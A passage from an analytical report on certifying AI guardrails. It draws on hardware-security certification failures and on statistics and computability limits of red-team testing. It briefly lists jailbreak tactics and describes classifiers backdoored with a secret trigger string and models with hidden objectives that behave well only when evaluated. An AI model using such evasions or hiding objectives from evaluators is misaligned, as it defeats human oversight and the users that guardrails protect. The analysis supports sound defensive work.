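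Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* states that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) had certified this function, and that nobody discovered a mathematical weakness in the process. Devices with the flaw had held FIPS 140-2 certificates and Common Criteria certificates at EAL5 and above since at least 2012. Evaluations of this kind assume a highly capable attacker, yet the Masaryk researchers found the flaw by noticing statistical patterns in a large number of keys collected from smartcards, without taking a chip apart or seeing its code. A laboratory with access to the design could have done the same analysis, but apparently none did, or none recognised what the patterns meant.

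Janovsky and other members of the Masaryk group later built a public database of certification documents. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) used it to trace how far the flaw had spread. They linked 16 certificates to it directly and found 119 more that referred to those 16. The database includes a 2012 BSI certificate for one of the affected chips, the M7892, with the vulnerable version 1.02.013 of the RSA library. BSI (2017) certified the same combination again, this time at EAL6 with one added requirement. The sec-certs entry *Infineon Security Controller M7892 B11* dates the second certificate to 5 September 2017, seven months after the researchers privately warned Infineon and six weeks before they told the public.

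BSI may by then have excluded the key generator or told buyers not to use it. A buyer could not tell from the certificate's title, which lists libraries but not their functions. The 2018 certificate, also in sec-certs, covers the chip with either the old library or a newer one, and so does BSI (2020). Covering the old library could be legitimate, since its other functions were sound and some products create their RSA keys elsewhere. But a customer who looked up the chip in 2020 would have found the vulnerable version named on a current certificate.

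Estonian citizens signed documents and voted online with identity cards that contained an affected chip. In June 2017 all EU governments received an incident report from an Austrian company, but it named two smartcard products and their supplier, not the chip inside them. According to Janovsky and colleagues, Estonia's government did not learn that its own cards were vulnerable until early September. Ars Technica's *Flaw crippling millions of crypto keys is worse than first disclosed* (2017) reports that the police suspended an estimated 760,000 cards in November. The match with the number of confirmed keys appears to be a coincidence. Estonia updated the existing cards rather than switching to a new one. Cybernetica, a company that worked on the repair, estimates in *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* that switching would have taken at least a year, partly because the new card would itself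 have needed certification.

In November 2019 another group of researchers announced TPM-Fail, a flaw in some trusted platform modules (TPMs), the components that store a computer's secret keys. These TPMs took slightly longer to sign a message with some secret values than with others, so an attacker who timed enough signatures could recover the key. One of the affected chips, from STMicroelectronics, had both a FIPS 140-2 certificate and a French Common Criteria certificate from 2018. The researchers named only that Common Criteria certificate, but Janovsky and colleagues found six that matched the vulnerable firmware. STMicroelectronics released corrected firmware. The official registries do not include the reason a certificate ended, so it is often hard to find out what happened to the old certificate in such cases. Janovsky and colleagues recommend adding the reason to the registries.

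Infineon's library had a second flaw, called EUCLEAK, which Thomas Roche of the security firm NinjaLab published in September 2024. It also leaked information through the time a calculation took. By NinjaLab's count, it had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. It was much less dangerous than ROCA, since an attacker needs physical access, expensive equipment and considerable skill. It affected the YubiKey 5, a popular login token whose firmware the owner cannot update. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that BSI issued three new certificates for Infineon TPMs with corrected software and was still analysing other products.

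The eighty evaluations may have provided far fewer than eighty chances to find the flaw. A smartcard usually consists of several layers, each with its own certificate. According to *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024), a vendor who builds on a certified chip has to show only that the new product uses the chip as instructed, and the evaluators do not examine the chip's security again.

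Svenda (2025), one of the discoverers of ROCA, offers another explanation in the talk *Breaking the Estonian ID*. Vendors know their own designs thoroughly but know little about advanced attacks, while laboratories know the attacks but have too little time to understand each design in depth. The certification body has some experts, but they do no testing themselves, and users don't know what the testing covered. If this is right, longer evaluations would help, and so would letting outside researchers examine certified products.

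### Flaws outside what was tested

In January 2010 the German security firm SySS showed that it could open encrypted USB drives from Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim without the password. The drives had FIPS 140-2 certificates at level 2, and their encryption was sound. But a program on the user's computer checked the password and, if it was correct, sent the drive a message to unlock. The message was the same for every drive of the same type, so anyone who could reproduce it could unlock those drives without a password. The flaw had presumably been in the design from the start. Kingston recalled its drives, and the other two companies issued updates.

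NIST initially thought the fault lay in the software that authorised decryption, not in the module it had validated, though it said it would consider changing its process. If so, the certificates were accurate even though a lost drive could expose the medical records on it. NIST's view is open to question, because FIPS 140-2 requires a level 2 module to authenticate its operator's role, and a drive that unlocks for a fixed message hardly does that.

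Two card terminals used in British shops are harder to classify. Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson of Cambridge University examined them in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2008). The manufacturers, Ingenico and Dione, had designed the terminals to erase their secret keys if someone opened the case. But the connection that carried the customer's PIN to the bank card ran outside the protected area, and many British cards received the PIN unencrypted. The researchers could tap the connection with simple tools. Visa had approved both terminals, and the banks' trade association described them as evaluated under Common Criteria. But GCHQ, the intelligence agency that ran the British scheme, told the researchers it had never certified them. The evaluation reports were not public, so neither shopkeepers nor cardholders could check what the evaluators had looked at.

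The tamper protection protected the keys as intended, which suggests that the PIN connection fell outside the test. But the terminals' whole purpose was to protect PINs, so evaluators arguably should have considered that connection. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a former Common Criteria evaluator's review of failed evaluations, agrees, treating the case as a failure of vulnerability analysis because nobody had thought of an attack that cheap.

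Certified parts can also be insecure when combined. In 2019 researchers announced Minerva, a timing flaw in the Athena IDProtect smartcard, which France had certified in 2012. The card used a cryptographic library with its own certificate. The library's security target described a secure set of functions and a fast set that had no protection against some attacks that measure a chip's power use. Janovsky and colleagues report that the card's developers had probably used the fast functions by mistake, and that the evaluators passed the card despite a clear warning in the documents. A guardrail has a similar weak point in the application code that receives the classifier's score and decides what to do with it.

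Vendors sometimes leave the most important threats out of a product's security evaluation. *Chain of trust* cites a certified network camera whose security target assumed that the network was secure. The certification report asserted that attackers had no chance of connecting a malicious device to that network. This assumption excluded the most obvious attack from the evaluation without making the camera any safer.

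### A flaw in the standard itself

A laboratory normally checks whether a product meets a standard, not whether the standard is sound. Dual EC DRBG was one of four methods of generating random numbers that NIST approved in 2006. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out that whoever had chosen certain constants in the standard could hold a secret number that would let them predict the generator's output. NSA had supplied the constants. In September 2013 newspapers reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that NSA had worked to weaken the standard. NIST advised against using Dual EC that month and removed it from the standard in 2015.

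For about seven years, a vendor could implement Dual EC as specified, pass every test and receive an accurate certificate for a generator that NSA could probably predict. Better laboratories would have made no difference, because the defect was in the specification they were testing against. Public criticism identified the problem within about a year, but the standard stayed in force for six more. After NIST withdrew the algorithm, modules could no longer offer it in approved mode. A guardrail certificate would likewise depend on whoever wrote the policy and the test prompts.

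The OpenSSL project, which produces one of the most widely used free encryption libraries, included Dual EC in a module that received its FIPS 140-2 certificate in 2012. In December 2013 the project announced that a bug, found by Stephen Checkoway and Matthew Green, had prevented any application from ever using the module's Dual EC generator. The module had passed the required known-answer tests, but the bug appeared only in ordinary operation. Apparently no customer had tried to use the generator in 18 months, or at least none had complained.

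The project chose not to fix the bug. Changing a validated module meant more paperwork and expense, and by then nobody wanted Dual EC to work, so the developers planned to remove it. The bug probably made OpenSSL's users safer, but it also showed that a laboratory could confirm that an algorithm's outputs were correct without anyone having run the product as a customer would.

Patel describes similar gaps in Common Criteria testing. Evaluators usually test each requirement separately, so they may never see how two functions interact. Some failures are so hard to trigger from outside that evaluators need a special build from the vendor, which differs from the one customers receive. Evaluators can easily run every test from their own computer when the product acts as a server, but may have to improvise when it acts as a client. Patel writes that testing therefore tends to be thinner where it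 is harder, and that the certificate does not show this. Patel worked in one laboratory under the US scheme and does not estimate how often testing is thinner for this reason.

### A flaw that came from meeting the requirements

Yubico, the maker of the YubiKey, sells a separate FIPS version to US government customers. In June 2019 it announced that some of these keys produced partly predictable numbers just after being plugged in. The self-tests that FIPS 140-2 requires at power-up left known data in the memory that held random values, and the first operations afterwards used some of it. The effect on RSA keys was small, but for one common type of digital signature, up to 80 of 256 supposedly random bits were predictable. An attacker who collected several signatures could use this to work out the secret key. Ordinary YubiKeys did not have the flaw.

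The mistake was Yubico's, since the standard did not require it to leave test data in memory. But the flaw was in code that existed only because of the certification requirement, and it affected only customers who had asked for a certified product. Yubico found the flaw itself in March 2019, less than a year after the FIPS keys went on sale. The corrected firmware received a FIPS certificate on 30 April, and the company offered free replacements.

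The self-tests are still useful because they detect faulty hardware and damaged software. But a feature required by a guardrail scheme can likewise introduce its own flaws. For example, if a scheme required products to log every blocked prompt, the logs would become a new store of sensitive text to protect.

### What the registries show

Famous cases cannot show how often certified products fail. The cases are famous because something went wrong, nobody knows how many similar flaws remain undiscovered, and researchers may choose certified products because breaking one attracts more attention.

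Janovsky and colleagues matched all 5,356 Common Criteria certificates then listed, active and archived, with the US National Vulnerability Database. They found at least one recorded vulnerability for 362 of them, or about 7%. Of the vulnerabilities, 59% became public after the product was certified and 41% before. The most common types of flaw were similar to those in open-source software, with buffer overflows (writing data beyond the memory set aside for it) at the top.

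The 7% is not a failure rate, because the researchers matched products by name and version, and only 684 certificates matched any product in the database's catalogue. Among those 684, the share with a vulnerability is 53%, but this figure is biased upward because a product often enters the catalogue only when someone reports a flaw in it. The true share could be almost anywhere between 7% and 53%, or higher, since many flaws never reach the database.

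The counts are biased in other ways too. Smartcards account for about a third of all certificates, but Janovsky and colleagues found only two distinct vulnerabilities for them, ROCA and a flaw in the chip behind Google's Titan security key. They think this is because the smartcard industry tends to report flaws through other channels, and they left smartcards out of the rest of their analysis. Popular software attracts more security researchers, so it collects more entries than an obscure product of the same quality. The matching also counted flaws anywhere in a product, including parts the evaluation had excluded. Janovsky and colleagues argue that this matches what users expect a certificate to cover. About 11% of the matches they checked by hand were wrong.

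With those limits in mind, they tested whether products with higher assurance levels had fewer or less serious vulnerabilities. They used rank correlation, which runs from −1 (one measure always falls as the other rises) to 1 (both always rise together), with 0 meaning no relationship:

| Feature of the evaluation | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
| --- | --- | --- |
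| Overall assurance level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |

Products with higher EALs had vulnerabilities of somewhat lower average severity, but EAL had almost no relationship with the number of vulnerabilities. The researchers call the relationship with severity strong, though most statisticians would call a correlation of −0.28 modest. It is encouraging for certification and consistent with the NIST and GAO figures. But simpler products are easier to certify at high levels, and may have less serious flaws because they are simple. To tell whether certification or simplicity explains the lower severity, someone would have to compare certified products with similar uncertified ones that had received as much attention from security researchers.

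The same team also read 25 maintenance updates, the documents that extend a certificate to a slightly changed product, for products that had acquired a vulnerability since certification. One vendor kept a vulnerable feature and updated the guidance to make sure it stayed switched off. Another took three years to fix three flaws that were already public when the product was certified. In several updates, the vendor argued that the flaw was outside the scope of the evaluation and gave its reasons in a report that was not public. *Chain of trust* likewise found vendors who responded to a vulnerability by narrowing what the certificate covered. This can be reasonable if a component cannot be updated, but it restores the certificate without fixing the vulnerability.

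*Chain of trust* also examined how far a single flaw could spread. By November 2023, the average smartcard relied on the security of nearly two other certified products, and 23% of all smartcards with valid certificates depended on the ten most heavily used chips. Across 15 groups of linked products, the researchers estimated that a critical flaw in the most widely used component could affect about 70% of its group on average. They excluded the largest group, with 707 products, because it was too big to check by hand. Anyone who learns of a flaw in a chip can also use these links to look up which products depend on it. Guardrail products built on the same open-weight classifier would share its weaknesses too, but no comparable register shows which products use it.

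### Patches, queues and expiry dates

Certification can make a known flaw harder to fix. NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* explains that when a vendor patches a validated module, the old version keeps its validation and the patched version has none, because nobody has tested the new code. NIST also regards unvalidated cryptography as giving federal data no protection. Taken literally, this means that an agency loses its protection when it installs an urgent fix, even if the patch closes a hole that attackers were already using. Patel describes the same dilemma under Common Criteria. Both systems have shorter procedures for small changes, but attackers can exploit a published flaw long before a vendor completes one.

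The wait can be long. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* follows an Intel module through the queue from June 2025 to May 2026:

| Stage | Days |
| --- | --- |
| Waiting for review to start | 250 |
| In review | 50 |
| Laboratory answering comments | 40 |
| Validation programme answering comments | 1 |

Not counting the laboratory's earlier testing, the module spent 341 days in the queue, nearly three-quarters of them waiting for review to begin. One module does not show what is typical, and the delay is not always the government's fault. According to NIST's *Modules In Process List*, updated on 30 November 2026, the laboratory must pay a fee before review can start, and the next step may at any time be up to the vendor, the laboratory or the programme. But NIST (2025) calls the process as a whole heavily manual and out of step with the speed of the technology industry, and NIST (2026) writes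 that reviewers have struggled to keep up with the number of modules and faster software releases. The agency is working on automating parts of the process.

Such delays would be a much bigger problem for a guardrail vendor. With a 341-day queue, the first version of Fable 5's safeguards would have been out of date before review began, and a vendor that waited for approval to release an update would have left customers exposed to a bypass that was already public. A faster scheme could approve some kinds of update in advance or retest automatically, but the certificate would then depend partly on the vendor's own procedures for making changes.

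Certificates also expire. Common Criteria certificates and new FIPS validations normally last five years. NIST also scheduled all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to move to the historical list after 21 September 2026, whatever the condition of the modules. Gervis (2025), in *What Happens on September 21, 2026?*, warned vendors that these certificates would stop supporting new federal sales on that date. Gervis works for SafeLogic, which sells validated cryptography and stood to gain from the deadline.

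A certificate's expiry date is a poor guide to whether the product is secure, though it does force vendors to meet newer requirements and keeps very old evaluations from circulating indefinitely. Under NIST's schedule, a FIPS 140-2 module would lose its active status even if it had no known flaw. Meanwhile, sec-certs lists BSI's 2017 certificate for the M7892 with the library that ROCA had broken as valid until September 2022.

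## What tests and proofs can establish about a classifier

A guardrail's verdict often has no undisputed correct answer to check it against, unlike the output of an encryption algorithm. A company can forbid "help with cyberattacks", but someone still has to decide which requests that covers. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Apostol Vassilev, 2025) gives the example "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks". A historian, a cryptography student or a thief could send this request, and no one can tell from its wording which of them did.

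Laboratories treat the labels that people give to test prompts as correct, which limits how precise a result can be. If careful reviewers would dispute 3% of the labels, a buyer can learn little from a reported miss rate of 1%, because every "miss" might be a prompt that another reviewer would have allowed. This limit doesn't apply to policies about the form of a text rather than its meaning. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) points out that a filter can check text against a list of banned phrases without error. However, people can evade such a filter by misspelling the phrases.

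### A test with no failures

Suppose the labels are right and a filter catches every attack in a test. Its true miss rate could still be above zero, because the test may not have included anything it would miss. If the true miss rate is *p* and the *n* test attacks are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

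- (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
- *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is about 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the miss rate were higher than this bound, more than 95% of such tests would have produced at least one miss. So 300 attacks without a miss support a claim that the miss rate is under 1%, and a claim that it is under 0.1% needs about 3,000. A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

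Choosing *n* is the hard part. Suppose a laboratory writes 72 attack scenarios, runs each one ten times and sees no failures. If all 720 runs are independent, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.42%. If only the scenarios are independent, *n* is 72 and the bound is about 4.1%. A classifier with no randomness gives the same verdict on the same text every time, so nine of the ten runs add no information. Repeats are more informative when the test includes an AI agent that behaves differently on each run, but they still cover only those 72 scenarios.

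Survey statisticians handle cases in between with a correlation, ρ, which measures how alike the runs of one scenario are. The effective number of independent runs is then 720 / (1 + 9ρ):

| Correlation between runs of the same scenario | Effective number of runs | 95% upper bound on miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 720 | 0.42% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.79% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% |

A test with no failures cannot show which row applies, because estimating the correlation requires failures to compare. A cautious certifier would therefore quote 4.1%. Even that figure is calculated as if the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks customers will face, but in practice someone at the laboratory chose them.

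### Repeated attempts and rare violations

A miss rate describes one attempt, but attackers can try many times. Suppose a filter blocks 99.3% of attempts. The chance that it blocks all of 100 independent attempts is 0.993¹⁰⁰, or 49.5%, so someone who makes 100 attempts gets through about half the time. With 500 attempts, the chance of getting through is 97%. To keep that chance to 5% over 100 attempts, the miss rate would have to be about 0.05%, and to demonstrate that rate a laboratory would need to run around 5,800 independent attacks without a miss.

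Real attempts are rarely independent. Resending a blocked prompt to a deterministic filter will never work, while someone who learns from each refusal will probably succeed more often than the calculation suggests.

Wrong blocks far outnumbered correct ones in the earlier example of an office application, and a much more accurate guardrail has the same problem if violations are rare enough. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 breaks the policy, and the guardrail has a miss rate of 1% and a false-block rate of 1%. Out of a million prompts, it blocks 99 of the 100 that break the policy and 9,999 of the 999,900 acceptable ones. Only about 1% of its blocks are correct, although the vendor could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy on both kinds of content. For half the blocks to be correct, the false-block rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000, and a laboratory would have to test some 30,000 acceptable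 prompts without a wrong block to show that the rate was that low. A certificate that gives both error rates is still useful, but each buyer has to combine them with an estimate of how much of its own traffic breaks the policy.

### Adaptive attackers and changing traffic

All these calculations assume that future prompts resemble the test prompts. An adaptive attacker deliberately breaks this assumption by studying a particular defence and changing tactics until something gets through. Suppose a filter misses 0.1% of the attacks in a large test, and all the misses are requests written as poems. An attacker who discovers this weakness will send only poems and may get through every time, even though the 0.1% miss rate is accurate for attacks drawn at random from the test set.

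Attackers can use many tactics to try to get past a classifier. Vassilev lists role-play scenarios, extreme politeness, conversations that escalate gradually, and pictures made of text characters that spell out a forbidden word. A laboratory can test a classifier against all of these, but an attacker will then look for a tactic the laboratory left out.

Amer and colleagues express the consequence as an inequality. Let α be the probability that an attacker is behind a given use of the system, σ the probability that this attacker gets forbidden content past the guardrail, and λ the smallest loss that results. The expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ. If one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker, attackers succeed half the time, and each success causes at least $200,000 of damage, the expected loss is at least $10 per use. Reducing the guardrail's average error on ordinary traffic does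 not lower this bound, because that error does not appear in the formula.

A laboratory can hire skilled attackers and report how many it used, how long they worked and what they found. Common Criteria evaluators already consider attackers' time and skill when they estimate attack potential. But the 3/*n* rule does not apply to such a test, because the attempts build on one another and a better team might succeed on its first day.

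Traffic can also change without any attacker. A guardrail might wrongly block 0.2% of ordinary office prompts and 5% of legitimate prompts from security engineers. If the engineers send 2% of all legitimate prompts, the overall false-block rate is about 0.3%. If the company expands its security team and their share rises to 20%, the rate rises to about 1.2% with no change to the classifier.

A guardrail can change the traffic it screens, because an AI agent whose action is blocked may try a different route to the same goal. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that scores on a fixed set of examples, or recordings of an agent working without a guardrail, may not be enough to predict how the agent and guardrail will perform together. A laboratory would have to run them together to find out.

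### Vassilev's incompleteness argument

Vassilev, who is a senior scientist at NIST, claims to have proved something much stronger than the limits of sampling. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published Vassilev (2026) in May, and on 9 June NIST announced the paper as proof that no fixed collection of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The argument adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which established that a fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses a 1974 version by Gregory Chaitin, which is about the length of computer programs. The 2025 manuscript sets out the proof roughly as follows:

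1. Take all the prompts that a policy forbids. There are infinitely many, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by putting harmless text in front of it.
2. Pick a large number *n*. For each forbidden prompt *x*, consider the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits". There are only finitely many shorter programs, so the statement is true for infinitely many prompts.
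3. Write a program that searches through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs. When it finds a proof of the statement for some prompt, it outputs that prompt and stops.
4. This program is short. It consists of some fixed code plus the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits to write down. For large *n*, the whole program is much shorter than *n* bits.
5. If the program ever output a prompt, a short program would have produced something that supposedly only long programs can produce. So it never finds a proof, even though the statement is true for infinitely many prompts.

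Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow from the proof. The unprovable statement is about how long a program must be to output the prompt, but a guardrail only has to detect that the prompt breaks the policy. The proof depends on a program being able to do this, since the search in step 3 goes through the forbidden prompts.

A simple policy shows the gap in the proof. Suppose a company forbids every prompt that contains the word "bomb". Infinitely many prompts contain it, so every step of the proof applies, yet a one-line filter enforces the policy without error. A filter that blocks all prompts also lets no attack through, but it is useless as a product because it blocks legitimate prompts too.

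*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) follows Vassilev's work and has a clearer structure. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. Hasan proves that, for large enough *n*, no fixed proof system can prove the joint statement that a case complies with the policy and has complexity above *n*. Hasan infers from this that no fixed verifier can certify every complex case that complies. But the joint statement can be unprovable only because the claim about complexity is unprovable. If a policy approves every binary string that starts with 0, a checker can confirm compliance by reading the first digit, however complex the rest of the string is.

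Vassilev also offers a version of the theorem for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. The proof has two cases. In one, short programs can output all the forbidden prompts, so the statement about program length is false. Vassilev counts the checker's failure to prove this statement as confirming the theorem, but a checker should not be able to prove a false statement. The other case repeats the original argument and has the same gap.

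NIST's practical advice is still sensible. It recommends that teams keep searching for new attacks, that developers keep updating guardrails against them, and that organisations prepare to limit the damage and recover when an attack succeeds. Vassilev wants to make new exploits too expensive for attackers to find. The theorem is weaker evidence for this advice than a large public competition the manuscript also cites, in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

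### Limits that do follow from computability

Other results in the theory of computation do apply to guardrails, but under narrower conditions. Amer and colleagues prove that, for a language model that can produce any text, a guardrail with no misses and no false blocks exists if and only if the policy is "decidable", meaning that some algorithm can always work out whether a given text breaks it. If the policy is undecidable, any guardrail that never misses must wrongly block infinitely many acceptable texts.

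Policies about what a computer program will do are often undecidable. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that searches for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The program is harmless only if no such number exists, which is Goldbach's conjecture, still an open problem when the paper was written in November 2026. Seeing a program open the safe proves that it is unsafe. But no fixed set of rules can correctly certify every safe program, because a program that has not opened the safe so far may open it at the next step.

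Real computers are finite, and Amer and colleagues accept that this makes a perfect guardrail possible in principle. If a model's outputs have a maximum length, there are only finitely many forbidden ones. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), whose title uses logicians' labels for two types of mathematical statement, argues that this is little help in practice. A machine with *n* bits of memory can be in up to 2ⁿ states, and real machines have billions of bits, so nobody could check every state.

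Pérez-Acle reaches a similar conclusion about time limits. If the rule is that a program must not open the safe within a set number of steps, a checker can test this by running the program for that many steps. But no checker that is much faster on every program can always be right. The proof constructs a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of the checker's verdict. When Pérez-Acle built such programs for eight checkers, the one that ran each program to the time limit was always right, and the seven faster ones were always wrong.

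Randomly generated programs were much easier to classify. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Watching the longest programs for eight steps missed 30% of the unsafe ones, but watching for 128 steps missed none. The programs were short sequences of simple instructions, so these rates are weak evidence about code written by AI agents. Still, they suggest that the theoretical limit matters mainly when someone designs a program to exploit it.

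Attackers might also exploit the fact that a guardrail usually has to be faster and cheaper to run than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker could hide a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, which cannot be solved without a preset amount of computing. The model has time to solve the puzzle, but the guardrail does not. The result depends on standard but unproven assumptions in cryptography, and on the guardrail having less computing power than the model.

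### Whether bounded claims survive

None of these theorems prevents a certifier from making a limited claim. A certifier could state that version 3.1 of a product, at a threshold of 0.5, missed 12 of 2,000 attacks in a named collection. This is a record of a test result, so the existence of unprovable truths does not affect it. If the 2,000 attacks were a random sample from a larger population, the certifier could add, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate for that population is below 1%.

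Amer and colleagues' theorem counts the texts on which a guardrail errs, but does not measure how often those texts come up. They also prove that for any fixed pattern of use, some guardrail catches every prohibited text and wrongly blocks acceptable text at a rate as low as one chooses, even if the policy is undecidable. The proof doesn't provide a general way to build such a guardrail. They recommend writing a requirement as a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary.

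Someone who agrees with Vassilev could reply that buyers do not care about a named collection of old attacks. They want to know whether the product will stop the next one, and a certificate may encourage them to believe it will. NIST argues against a "one and done" approach to security in its announcement for roughly this reason. This is a good argument for short-lived certificates and regular retesting, and it does not depend on Gödel's work, but it does not show that bounded claims are false or useless. NIST validates cryptographic modules without promising that nobody will ever break them.

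### Certificates with a stated confidence

*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for making bounded claims of this kind. It applies to guardrails in which a general-purpose language model decides what to block by following written instructions, called a system prompt. Many of these models return only a verdict and no score, so there is no threshold to adjust, and the procedure adjusts the instructions instead.

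The simpler of the two methods generates a pool of candidate instructions, then tests each one on labelled attacks that were not used to write them. It calculates an upper bound on each candidate's miss rate, discards those whose bound is above the target, and picks the remaining one that lets through the largest share of acceptable content. If no candidate qualifies, it certifies nothing.

If someone tries 20 sets of instructions, one may do well by luck, so the 3/*n* rule needs a correction for the number of candidates. To be 95% confident in the whole procedure, the researchers would test each candidate at 99.75% confidence, which raises the bound for a candidate with no misses from about 3/*n* to about 6/*n*. Certifying a miss rate below 1% then takes about 600 attacks without a miss instead of 300. The same problem arises when a vendor tries 20 settings on a laboratory's test set and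 submits the best one. A certifier who doesn't know about the other 19 will overstate the result.

Resubmission is harder to handle because a vendor can learn from each failed attempt. The second method allows this learning but strictly limits how much information the attempts can reveal about the protected test data. When that limit is reached, the search has to stop. A certification scheme that lets vendors fix their product and try again would need a similar limit or a fresh set of attacks each time.

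Jawad and colleagues tried both methods on four datasets covering prompt injection, system prompt leaks and disclosure of sensitive information. The instructions they selected consistently kept the miss rate within the target on held-out examples. But those examples came from the same datasets, and the guarantee holds only if test attacks and future attacks are independent draws from the same source. It also assumes that the model always returns the same verdict on the same text and that the provider does not update the model. Even if these assumptions hold, 95% confidence means that up to one in twenty such procedures could certify a wrong bound.

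### Proofs about regions inside a classifier

Testing covers individual prompts. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) try to prove a property of infinitely many possible inputs at once. The type of classifier they study turns a text into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Its last step multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

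The researchers fed 10,000 toxic texts into a classifier and drew a box around the resulting points. The classifier's last step is simple enough that they could calculate exactly which corner of the box gets the lowest score. If that corner scores above the threshold, the classifier would flag every point in the box, and the researchers could certify the whole region.

They applied this to three toxicity classifiers they had trained from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Every box failed at both thresholds they tried, whether they drew one large box or several small ones, and they describe these failures as safety holes. They also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the points and calculated what share of them each classifier would flag. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, the share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. A stricter threshold raised BERT's share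 to 100%.

The holes may not matter, because the worst corner of a box may be a point that no actual text produces. The researchers could not turn the failing points back into prompts to check. Some boxes, especially the one for GPT-2, also contained many harmless texts, which a good classifier should score low. The single box for Llama had the opposite problem and contained only 23% of the toxic texts that the researchers had held back to test it.

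Even if a box passed, the proof would cover only the classifier's last step. It would guarantee that the classifier flags any text whose point falls inside the box, but not that a toxic text's point stays there when an attacker rewords the text to move it out. For now, the method is more useful for comparing classifiers than for certifying them.

### Rules that software can enforce exactly

Proofs are much more useful when the rule is about an action, such as a payment. Ray describes an assistant that sends e-mails and makes payments under three rules. It must not send personal data to anyone who isn't on an approved list, pay any recipient more than a set amount per day, or send anything after the user withdraws permission. Software can enforce the payment cap and the withdrawal of permission exactly, because it only has to add up amounts or record an event. The rule on personal data relies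 on a classifier to judge what a message contains, so its enforcement is only as good as that classifier.

A guardrail that acts before each step cannot enforce some rules, even exact ones such as "every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation". When the assistant requests a payment, the guardrail cannot determine whether a confirmation will follow, and it cannot reverse the payment once the money has been sent.

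Amer and colleagues reach a similar result for software that watches a running program. Such software can enforce a ban on specified actions perfectly if it sees every action and can stop each one in time. In the forged invoice example, a certifier could therefore vouch that the accounts department's assistant cannot pay an account that isn't on file, provided all payments go through the check, but could not give the same assurance that the filter will recognise every forged invoice.

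For rules that need a classifier, Ray shows that the information a guardrail receives determines the lowest possible false-block rate for each miss rate. No combination of classifiers using the same information can go below that rate. Lowering it requires better information, such as the whole conversation rather than only the latest message.

Ray also describes a certificate that limits the chance of missing a violation, calculated from a sample of past violations, and warns that a guardrail might be able to meet it only by blocking everything. In the standard version of this method, that happens whenever the sample is too small for the target miss rate, as it is with 50 past violations and a target of 1%. A certificate that gives a miss rate without a false-block rate could therefore describe a product that blocks every prompt. The calculation also assumes that future violations resemble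 past ones, so the certified limit does not apply to attackers who change their wording to fool the classifier.

### Properties that behaviour does not reveal

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that testing only a system's behaviour cannot verify some of its properties. Their main example is an AI model with a hidden objective. If the model behaves well whenever it is being evaluated, no number of behavioural tests will distinguish it from a model without a hidden objective. They call assurance "fragile" when an independent party cannot reproduce the check or when the evidence does not support the claim. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks on AI, and argue that many require evidence about properties that behavioural tests cannot verify, and that independent evaluators do not have enough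 access to provide this evidence.

They exclude a large class of claims from this criticism. They think behavioural tests are often adequate when testers can break a property into specific parts and a failure would have moderate consequences. A guardrail's miss rate on a defined type of content largely fits this description, so their paper supports certifying it, at least where a single miss would not be catastrophic.

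A certifier could report that it found no backdoor in a classifier, but behavioural testing would give it almost no grounds for saying that there isn't one. Someone who trains a classifier could teach it to pass any text that contains a secret string of characters. A laboratory that doesn't know the string would almost certainly never include it in a test, so the classifier could still get an excellent score. A vendor that builds its product on another organisation's model might not know about the backdoor either.

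Seth and Sankarapu also recommend examining the inside of the model. They cite experiments in which simple detectors, trained on a language model's internal signals, caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But they concede that such methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap, and nobody has shown that those detectors would find a backdoor in a guardrail. A laboratory can download an open-weight classifier and look for a backdoor, but it would need the provider's permission to examine a cloud filtering service in the same way.

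## Benchmark results for guardrails

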